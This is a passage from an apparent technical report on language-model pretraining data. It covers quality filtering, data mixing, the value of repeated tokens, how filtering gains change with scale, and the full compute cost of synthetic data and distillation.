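FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, is the other influential corpus of this kind. Its developers used Llama 3 to rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to predict those ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. Su and colleagues ran this classifier and DCLM's on the same crawl. Only 10% of the pages selected by at least one classifier were selected by both. Models trained on the two selections still had almost the same average score, 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier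 and 58.4 for DCLM's, so good classifiers don't seem to all find a single set of best pages.

A strict cut-off raises the average quality of the corpus but leaves less text. In the DataComp-LM runs at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, models trained on the top 10% of the text scored 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Doubling the amount of text therefore lost 2.3 points, most of the 2.7-point gain. The best cut-off loosens as runs get larger. In the Apple study, it went from the top 3% at 10^20 FLOP to the top 30% at 10^23 FLOP.

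Su and colleagues eased this trade-off by combining three classifiers. They sorted pages into 20 ranks by each classifier's score and gave every page its best rank. They then judged each rank by how well a partly trained model performed after further training with extra text from that rank. The combined method labelled 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers, without lowering the average test score.

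Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of real text, about four times as many as DCLM-Baseline. After a trillion tokens of training, models trained on Nemotron-CC and DCLM-Baseline scored 53.0 and 53.4 on MMLU. The larger corpus therefore saved almost no compute at that training length, as expected in a run too short to exhaust the smaller one. A high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC reached 59.0, but nearly half of that subset is rewritten text, so the gain can't be attributed to curation alone.

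UltraFineWeb (2025) tests the good examples more carefully. It adds candidate text to an almost complete training run, checks whether scores improve, and uses the successful candidates to train a fastText classifier. The 12-fold data gain in the crossed experiment is this corpus's gain over OpenWebText, which makes it hard to compare with any multiplier over C4 or RefinedWeb.

The Apple study explicitly trains its classifier to find web pages similar to benchmark questions. Its method, BETR, starts with over 14,000 practice questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web pages. For each question, BETR ranks the pages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's, then scores each page by its best rank across all questions. It then trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth. The researchers trained 53 models on each corpus and fitted scaling curves, which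 is much firmer evidence than a pair of scores.

On the pool behind DCLM-Baseline, BETR reduced compute by 4.7× compared with no classifier and by 1.8× compared with DCLM's classifier. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a saving of about 2.6× for DCLM's classifier, on top of extraction, rules and deduplication. On Nemotron-CC's pool, which has better deduplication and some rewritten text, the same calculation gives only 1.9×. BETR's saving over no classifier on that pool ranged from 1.8× on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4× on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

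### Setting the proportions of sources

At first, developers set the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources by judgement. Li and colleagues tested one such mixture, 67% Common Crawl text and 33% curated sources, based on the proportions used for the first Llama model and RedPajama.

Adding the curated sources raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Filtering the curated sources with the same classifier did not reverse the loss. The best filtered web pages were apparently more useful for the CORE tests than a typical book or code file. However, CORE includes little code or advanced mathematics, and Li and colleagues added both to the corpus for their largest run.

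Automatic methods use small, cheap models to set the proportions for a large one. DoReMi (2023) first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model and watches its excess loss on each source, which is how far its error exceeds that of the reference model. A high excess loss suggests that there is still something to learn, so the method raises the weight of that source:

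$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \, e^{\eta \lambda_i}$$

Here w_i is the weight of source i, λ_i its excess loss and η a step size. After each update the method rescales the weights to sum to 1, and the large model trains on data mixed according to the average weights over the run. On The Pile, weights from 280-million-parameter models let an 8-billion-parameter model reach the accuracy of the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. That baseline comes from a corpus that was already weak for general questions.

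RegMix (2024) trained 512 models of a million parameters each on random data mixtures, using a billion tokens per model, and fitted a regression that predicts loss from the mixture proportions. It then used the regression to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. All 512 runs together take only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the resulting mixture matched or beat DoReMi's. General web text was a better guide to test performance than Wikipedia, which fits what Li and colleagues found.

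The method behind ClimbMix (2025) groups web pages by their embeddings instead of by named source, so a group might contain medical advice from many different sites. It trains small models on trial mixtures of the groups, fits a predictor to their scores, and concentrates the next round of trials on the mixtures the predictor rates highest. The Apple researchers object that all such methods treat the pages within a group as equally good, whereas a classifier can score each page separately.

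Attempts to reproduce the gains from automatic mixing have been disappointing. *Aioli* (2024) compared several methods, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat equal proportions on average test perplexity. ClimbMix gave nanochat a 1.37× saving in an independent test, but it replaced the pages as well as their proportions. There is therefore little evidence that changing proportions alone produces a large, general saving.

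### Savings that overlap

At 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, better extraction was worth about 2×, deduplication 1.5× and the classifier 1.7×. Multiplying them gives about 5×, but replacing C4 with DCLM-Baseline at the same budget saved only 3.7×. Part of the gap arises because C4 was not raw text and had already had some cleaning. The rest is probably overlap, since several steps remove the same text or supply the same kind of improvement:

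- Extraction and deduplication both remove menus and notices that recur across a site.
- The different deduplication methods find many of the same copies, which is why their separate gains were twice their joint gain.
- Rules and classifiers both reject spam and badly formed pages.
- Classifiers and curated sources both raise the proportion of clear, informative text, so adding curated sources helped C4 and hurt DCLM-Baseline.

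A multiplier for one step therefore applies only at that step's place in a particular pipeline. To find the data multiplier for the whole corpus, an experimenter has to train on both the original and the finished corpus and compare the results.

Training both corpora with poor settings can hide part of the gain from better data. Li and colleagues describe their gains from filtering and from better training settings as independent, but their scores suggest that each increases the other. At 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, the classifier added 2.7 points with the old settings and 4.4 with better ones. At 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, DCLM-Baseline led C4 by 4.2 points with a learning rate ten times too low and by 6.5 with the best rate. These are mostly single runs, but the pattern appears at both budgets. Using poor settings for the old corpus alone has the opposite effect and inflates the data multiplier, as the 11×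 for C4 showed.

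## Testing whether the data gain survives at larger scale

The crossed experiment measured its 12-fold data gain at 10^19 FLOP, and the largest training runs now use at least ten million times as much compute. Evidence on how the gain changes between those scales is mixed. DCLM-Baseline's compute saving over C4 grew from about 3.7× at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP to 6.1× at 5.7 × 10^21. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that the unfiltered corpus was best when models were trained until more compute hardly helped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites that result as an example of a gain that shrinks with compute, unlike the gains from scale-dependent architectures such as the Transformer, which grow.

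### Limited capacity and limited text

Filtering helps small models partly because they have little room. Whatever a small model learns about spam and site menus displaces something more useful. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple linear model that can store only r patterns. Each pattern in the text has a weight σ, which is larger for common and strong patterns. Training stores the r patterns with the largest weights, and the avoidable error that remains is

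$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2$$

Suppose the text contains two junk patterns with weights 3 and 2.5 and a useful one with weight 2. A model with room for two patterns learns only the junk, so filtering out either junk pattern makes room for the useful one. A model with room for all three learns the useful pattern anyway, so filtering doesn't help it. Real networks are far more complicated, but on this account the benefit of filtering should shrink as models grow.

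Filtering also has a drawback that grows with scale, because a long training run has to repeat a strictly filtered corpus many times. Each pass improves the model less than the one before, until new text of lower quality helps more than another pass over the best pages.

### What a repeated token is worth

The standard formula for this loss of value comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes over the corpus. Their formula assumes that every pass is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. The values of successive passes then form a geometric series, whose sum is approximately

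$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D_eff is the number of fresh tokens that would have taught the model as much. The fitted value of R* is about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and D_eff cannot exceed about 16.4 times U, however long the run.

In the paper, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion unique tokens. That gap is small, but closing it would take about 20% more compute, according to the paper's scaling curve for C4. People often summarise the paper as showing that four epochs on the same data are almost as good as training on unique data, which leaves out this extra compute.

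To see what repetition means for filtering, take a developer with 10 trillion tokens of web text who wants to train on 20 trillion. Without a filter, the run makes two passes, so R is 1 and the formula gives 19.7 trillion effective tokens. If a filter keeps only the best 1 trillion, the run makes 20 passes and gets

$$1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-19/15.4}\right) \approx 11.9 \text{ trillion}$$

The filtered text must therefore be worth about 1.65 times as much per token to break even. That figure depends heavily on how long the run is and how strict the filter is.

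| Training tokens | Effective tokens, best 1 trillion | Effective tokens, best 3 trillion | Effective tokens, all 10 trillion | Break-even for best 1 trillion | Break-even for best 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| 20 trillion | 11.9 trillion | 17.2 trillion | 19.7 trillion | 1.65× | 1.14× |
| 100 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion | 78.2 trillion | 4.8× | 1.8× |

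These break-even values can be roughly compared with data multipliers. In the fit by Muennighoff and colleagues, loss falls equally fast with parameters and with tokens, so making each token worth q times as much cuts the compute needed by about a factor of q, if the developer also rebalances the model's size. DCLM's classifier, which keeps the top tenth of pages, cut compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in runs without much repetition. That saving would roughly match or exceed the break-even value at 20 trillion tokens but fall far short of it at 100 trillion.

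The formula probably overstates the value of repeated data. It cannot represent harm from extra passes, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded from their fit most of the runs in which too many epochs raised the loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

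Chai and Xiong also found that the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after four to five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. Under the 2023 formula, this takes about 25 passes. With the newer figures, the 20 passes in the example would give at most 10.5 trillion effective tokens, and the break-even would rise to at least 1.8.

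They found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text at equal compute, depends on a single quantity:

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R_{\text{ep}} - 1)\,N}{U}$$

R_ep is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and ΔL is the extra loss in bits per byte of text. After many passes, R_ep is close to D/U, so z is close to ND/U², or C/6U². At the same compute, a filter that keeps a tenth of the corpus therefore raises z about a hundredfold. A corpus ten times larger allows a hundred times the compute with the same extra loss. In separate runs on a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

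Muennighoff and colleagues recommend that developers who run short of text put slightly more of their compute into extra epochs than into a larger model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the formula and recommends larger models with fewer epochs. Models trained with its recommended configurations had better perplexity and benchmark results in every setting than models trained with those of the competing formulas. At the same compute, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so a developer who followed this advice would make fewer passes over a strictly filtered corpus.

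### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues looked for the best result a corpus can give when compute is unlimited. Nobody can do that for all of Common Crawl, so they took random samples of the raw crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them for many epochs. They tuned weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero, and scored the models by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text.

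On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which requires a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. RefinedWeb's full set of rules kept 13%, and the complete DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%. At low compute, training on the raw text gave the worst results, and for the 15-million-parameter model there was no sign that the raw text would ever overtake most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions.

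Even deliberately bad text did surprisingly little harm. The researchers added documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the largest amount. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and the model may be learning from that. Documents made of random letters helped less, but the harm they did also shrank as models grew.

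More capacity does not help a model distinguish true statements from false ones that look like good text. Mohri and colleagues used GPT5-mini to check pages in the crawl that matched questions from four MMLU subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. The check was brief and used subjects with rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics on which the web has many errors.

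The compute needed for raw text to overtake filtered text rises quickly as the sample grows. To beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a raw sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never did better with raw text on the largest sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that raw text would overtake filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs.

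A budget of 10^30 FLOP is 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is also more than a billion times the compute at which the billion-parameter model crossed over on the largest sample. The two versions of the extrapolation agree, but that isn't very reassuring because they extend so far beyond the same small runs. They also imply very different models at 10^30 FLOP. One has about 17 trillion parameters and makes about 40 passes over the data, while the other has about 170 trillion and makes four.

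The result only shows which corpus is best when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, and the researchers expect filtering to stay important while compute is the bottleneck. The data multiplier over raw text must fall to 1 by the crossover, but the experiment doesn't show how fast it falls. The 10^30 figure also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules. A filter as strict as DCLM's leaves less text, so it would probably lose its lead earlier.

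The comparison with DCLM-Baseline was weak because it used only 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, 2.1% of 670 million. Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens, and the raw sample still performed better. The evidence is also limited because they trained only dense models, without synthetic data or post-training, and because a small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl.

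### How the best filter changes with the budget

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) proposed that the gain from choosing data could grow with scale. Error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, and a constant data multiplier shifts that curve without changing its slope. The paper argued that discarding the right examples could change the curve's shape, in theory making error fall exponentially. It reported better than power-law scaling in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets.

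The theory needs a very good way of ranking examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores breaks down once 30% or less of the data remains, which is where the theory predicted the largest gains. In language modelling, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that its selection method, BETR, kept a fairly steady lead over other filters from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, which is a valuable multiplier but not a new scaling law.

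Later research began matching the filter to the amount of training. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million examples. A popular filter that keeps about 10% of the pool raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each example more than 30 times.

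The best cut-off also loosened as the budget grew, with the top 10% to 20% working best for 32 million examples and the top 40% for 640 million. For each quality band, Goyal and colleagues fitted an initial value and the rate at which repetition reduces it, then used these to predict the best combination of bands for a given budget. Their crossover point shouldn't be applied to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another. A pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons, and the researchers warn that the reversal might come much later with such a pool.

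For language models, the best cut-off in the Apple study loosened even though no text repeated, which points to capacity. The study's fitted rule for the percentage of tokens to keep is

$$F_{\text{opt}} = 4 \times 10^{-5}\, C^{0.25}$$

There are good reasons not to take the rule literally. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the largest current runs, but the researchers tested only four cut-offs, on runs below 10^22 FLOP. The shift was also much more gradual when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a range of cut-offs for ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend with compute after allowing for noise. It suggests that the trend in the Apple results came from extrapolation.

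The longest of the Apple runs, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The model trained on BETR's selection scored 66.5, and the one trained without selection scored 63.3. After a tenth as many tokens, the scores had been 62.3 and 56.0, so the lead fell from 6.3 points to 3.2. But scores rise more slowly in longer runs, so a smaller lead can represent a similar saving in tokens. If each model's score follows a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, training without selection would need about 7 times as many tokens to match BETR's shorter run, and BETR would need about a sixth of the tokens to match the longer run without selection. The saving therefore shrank little, if at all.

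The unfiltered pool in that comparison had already been cleaned with RefinedWeb's rules, and the score averages the same tests that BETR targets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) gives some further support for filtering in moderately long runs. Its filter beat random sampling on eight common tasks for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens. None of these runs repeated a small corpus many times, so they are better evidence about the effects of model capacity than about those of data scarcity.

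*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, the pool, ten times larger, from which DCLM's classifier selects. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline did better at every compute budget tested, but only after the researchers increased the weight decay. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. With the default weight decay, ten passes scored 0.489 on CORE. Doubling the weight decay raised that to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for a single pass over DCLM-Baseline.

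This experiment weakens the case against strict filters, because some of the apparent harm from repeating data comes from using settings meant for one pass. It doesn't settle whether strict filters are better for very long runs. RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered corpus, never had to be repeated, and Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over it would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

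A developer can also repeat the best pages more often than the rest. Fang and colleagues built 138-billion-token training sets from a corpus only twice that size and full of duplicates. Training on a random sample gave a CORE score of 34.1. Choosing the best pages and using each about three times raised the score to 40.4, and allowing up to five copies of the very best pages and fewer of the others raised it to 41.2. The difference between the last two scores may be noise, but both methods show that a developer has options between one strict filter and no filter.

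### Training past the compute-optimal point

For a given amount of training compute, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Developers usually train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models take less compute to run. Mohri and colleagues used 600 tokens per parameter in their extrapolation, following DeepSeek V4. Such overtraining uses up a filtered corpus much sooner. The table shows two ways to spend 10^26 FLOP, with DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens as the strict corpus and its 24-trillion-token parent pool as the loose one.

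| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over strict corpus | Passes over loose corpus | Break-even value of strict text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.1× |
| 600 | 170 billion | 100 trillion | 26 | 4.2 | 1.8× |

The break-even values come from the 2023 repetition formula. At 20 tokens per parameter, almost any useful filter gains more than it loses to repetition. At 600, DCLM's classifier would be close to break-even, given its measured saving of 1.7× to 2.6×. Duplicates in DCLM-Baseline add to the repetition, since 26 passes would show the model many pages far more than 26 times.

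Two things reduce the effect. An overtrained model is smaller, so it has less capacity to waste on poor text and can gain more from filtering. It also seems to tolerate repeated data better. Fang and colleagues found that runs with more tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more often before a single pass over RefinedWeb matched them. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the penalty depends mainly on total compute and corpus size, so it rises by only about a fifth between the two rows of the table. How much overtraining hurts strict filters therefore depends on which formula is right, and nobody has published a test at this scale.

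### A test that could justify extrapolation

Researchers usually test a filter by training small models on the full corpora and assuming that the best filter will also be best at larger scale. A small run never exhausts the strict corpus, so it measures the filter's benefit without the harm from repeating data. This can make small trials very misleading, as Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed in *Repetition Mismatch*. They looked for the best mixture of ordinary web text and a small set of Wikipedia articles for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. When they estimated the best share of web text from a trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens, the estimate was off by 85 percentage points.

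The remedy is to shrink the corpora along with the run. If a trial uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of each corpus, the number of passes over each corpus stays the same. This cut the error to 0.10. But for a model with 30 million parameters, it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55, so the trial models can't be too small.

For the overtrained 10^26 FLOP run, a matched series of trials would look like this:

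| Budget | Parameters | Training tokens | Sample of strict corpus | Sample of loose corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 53 million | 32 billion | 1.2 billion | 7.6 billion |
| 10^20 FLOP | 170 million | 100 billion | 3.8 billion | 24 billion |
| 10^21 FLOP | 530 million | 320 billion | 12 billion | 76 billion |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 billion | 1 trillion | 38 billion | 240 billion |

Every run makes 26 passes over its strict sample or 4.2 over its loose one. The ratio z also stays constant down each column of samples, so a trend in the multiplier would mainly reflect the growing size of the model. A parallel series with one pass over each corpus would measure the filter's benefit without repetition. The difference between the two series is how much of that benefit is lost when limited text has to be repeated.

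Some details could easily spoil the comparison:

- At one budget, say 10^21 FLOP, the experimenter should also train on the strict corpus for 1, 4 and 10 passes, to check which repetition formula fits.
- Weight decay needs separate tuning for each number of passes. Fang and colleagues suggest raising it with the square root of the number of passes, which means about fivefold for 26. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) likewise argues that a scaling law is of little use for planning without a rule for adjusting such settings.
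- The samples should keep whole groups of duplicates together. In the count by Fang and colleagues, near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of one built from 20 times as much of the crawl.
- Each pass should cover the whole sample before any text repeats. Chai and Xiong found that replaying one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same text and the same number of repeats.
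- An intermediate filter, such as one that keeps the top 30%, belongs in the test as well, because the best choice for the large run may be neither extreme.

The experimenter would then plot the logarithm of the data multiplier against the logarithm of compute. A straight line across all four budgets, whether flat or sloped, would be a reasonable basis for extrapolation, especially if it correctly predicted the result of a run at 10^23 FLOP that was left out of the fit. Extrapolation would not be reasonable if the line curved, or if loss and benchmark scores gave results in opposite directions.

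Even if the four multipliers fall on a straight line, an error of 12% in each, about what half a point of noise in CORE produces, would make the projection to 10^26 FLOP uncertain by a factor of 1.8 either way at two standard deviations. A modest decline in the multiplier as compute grows would matter even more. A multiplier of 12 at 10^19 FLOP that lost a quarter of its value with every tenfold increase in compute would be 6.8 at 10^21 and 1.6 at 10^26. With the recipe multiplier fixed at 3.7, the data share would drop from 66% at 10^19 to 26% at 10^26.

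## Counting the full cost of synthetic data and distillation

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it, use worse text, or have a model write more. Model-written text has produced some of the largest reported savings, with several experiments reaching the same performance with 5 to 10 times less training. Those figures usually count only the compute used to train the final model and leave out the compute another model used to write the text. Including that compute reduces the saving and sometimes eliminates it.

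Patel and Han's crossed experiment left out synthetic text, but estimates based on released models reflect an unknown amount of it, often generated by models of unknown size.

### How models produce training text

In rewriting, the developer gives a language model an existing web page and an instruction, such as to restate it as an encyclopedia article or turn it into questions and answers, then adds the result to the corpus. The facts come from the page, so the rewriting model can be quite small. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts. They used the best combination to build FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens made of web pages rewritten as mathematical explanations, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials.

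To generate a textbook, a model starts from a topic or a few keywords and writes a chapter or a set of exercises from what it already knows, so developers have usually chosen a large model. Microsoft's Phi models made this method famous in 2023. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data vendor DatologyAI, early Phi models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text, yet outperformed models up to ten times larger. The small compute figures for such models exclude the compute used by the much larger model that wrote the textbooks. The developers of Phi-4, a later model that also used rewritten web text, acknowledged that textbook-style data can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

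For problems with checkable answers, a developer can have a model generate several reasoning traces per problem and keep only those that pass an automated check, such as a test suite for code or a known answer in mathematics. If one attempt in four passes, each trace kept takes as much compute as four attempts. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a related pipeline that produces verified demonstrations of tool use in simulated and real environments. Such traces mostly go into post-training.

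A more direct form of distillation trains a student to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generates, or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than a single chosen token. Either way, the teacher processes each token once, which takes about two operations per parameter.

### The compute behind the final model

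DistilBERT nearly matched BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if BERT's own training isn't counted. A developer starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, using 103% of BERT's compute in total to get a slightly worse model. The benefit is a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

A generated corpus works in much the same way, except that several models can share it. Let B be the compute a student would need without the synthetic text, S the compute to train it with the synthetic text, and G the compute to generate that text. If n students train on it, the compute multiplier is

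$$M(n) = \frac{nB}{nS + G}$$

Take an invented student with 1.67 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, all written by a teacher with 30 billion parameters:

- Training the student takes 6 × 1.67 × 10^9 × 10^12, or about 10^22 FLOP.
- Generating the tokens takes 2 × 30 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Without the synthetic text, the student would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP to perform equally well.

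Counting only the student's own training gives a multiplier of 5. With generation included, training a single student takes 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than it would have taken without the teacher. If a second student reuses the generated data, the two together take 8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 10 × 10^22. The last column of the table shows the effect on the data share, assuming the recipe multiplier of 3.7 from the crossed experiment.

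| Students trained on the text | Compute per student | Compute multiplier | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.7× | None: the text costs more than it saves |
| 2 | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.25× | 15% |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.1× | 47% |
| Any number, generation ignored | 10^22 FLOP | 5× | 55% |

These figures still leave out the compute used to train the teacher. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 30-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and it would take the savings from five students to offset both that training and generating the text. If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many recent models of that size might have, its training would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and offsetting the total would take the savings from about 70 students.

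Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that already runs the teacher for paying customers would have trained it anyway, so the only extra compute is what it uses to generate the data. But a forecast of what a fixed amount of compute can achieve has to include every run the final model depends on.

Counting FLOP can also understate the cost of generation. A model writes one token at a time, and unless it handles many documents at once, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A developer who pays by the hour also pays for this waiting time, which the FLOP count leaves out.

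Rewriting avoids most of this expense because it works with small models. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge each training run for the rewriting it needs:

$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and R is the proportion of training tokens that it wrote. The 4 is the sum of two operations per parameter to read a source token and two to write a new one. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 30% of the invented student's trillion training tokens, the rewriting would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the student's training compute. The rewritten data could save at least that much compute even if it were used to train only one model.

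The formula holds only when the rewritten page is as long as the source. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewritten pages averaged 708 tokens and source pages averaged 1,243. At those lengths, each rewritten token would require about 5.5 operations per parameter instead of 4, because the model processes more source tokens than it generates.

Sharing a synthetic corpus lowers the compute per user much further. By the same formula, generating all of FinePhrase with SmolLM2, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters, took about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Any developer can download the corpus, so the compute per user could become negligible.

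### Measured savings from rephrasing

The Kimi K2 report gives a small example of why restating text helps. A model can't absorb a factual text in one pass, but many identical passes encourage it to memorise the wording. The Kimi Team's pipeline splits a long document into segments, rewrites each in varied styles with the earlier text as context, joins the results, and checks that the meaning still matches the source. The team continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

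| Training text | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten passes | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, ten passes | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, one pass each | 28.94% |

The model saw the material ten times in every case, so the variety of wording probably accounts for most of the gain. The comparison doesn't give a compute multiplier because it lacks a scaling curve showing how much extra training would have raised accuracy by five points. For the final corpus, the team rewrote each source at most twice.

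DatologyAI reports much larger savings, but it sells the curation platform behind them and so has a commercial interest in reporting large ones. It trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a saving of 7.7×. The saving was 2.7× against the best rewritten part of Nemotron-CC.

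Counting the compute used for rewriting lowers the 7.7× multiplier only a little. The shorter run took about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP and used 9.3 billion synthetic tokens. Producing those tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would add 3 × 10^20 FLOP and reduce the multiplier to about 6.

The choice of baseline matters more. RedPajama is lightly curated, whereas BeyondWeb rewrites a high-quality selection from the DataComp-LM corpus. In the DataComp-LM runs, replacing RedPajama with DCLM-Baseline saved 5.1× without any rewriting, so a good deal of the 7.7× probably comes from ordinary data selection.

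A smaller DatologyAI experiment compared rewriting web text with repeating it or adding more. A one-billion-parameter model that made two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. A model that saw the same text once in the original and once rewritten averaged 49.2%. Training on twice as much original web text gave 46.2%, so rewriting did more than supply extra tokens. However, many of the rewritten formats resemble benchmark questions, which may account for part of that lead.

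Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared the models by loss instead of benchmark scores, using 14 kinds of English text from The Pile and Wikipedia articles. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

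The compute used for generation matters more here because the rewriting model had 7 billion parameters, while the student in the main comparisons had only one billion. Training that student takes 6 × 10^9 operations per token. Rewriting a third of the tokens adds about 9 × 10^9 operations per training token, which is more than the training itself. If only one student uses the text, the compute saving falls from 5–10× to about 2–4×. The web text was also an unfiltered crawl, and good filtering alone gives savings of that size for much less compute. The experiment is good evidence that mixing rewritten and original text works better than using either alone, but it doesn't show that rewriting would save much on top of good curation.

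The best proportion was usually near 30% for rewritten text. For textbook-style text, it was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama rewriting model was consistently better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb* found an even earlier plateau, with average scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% for rewriting models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A large rewriting model therefore uses more compute for little improvement, at least on these tests.

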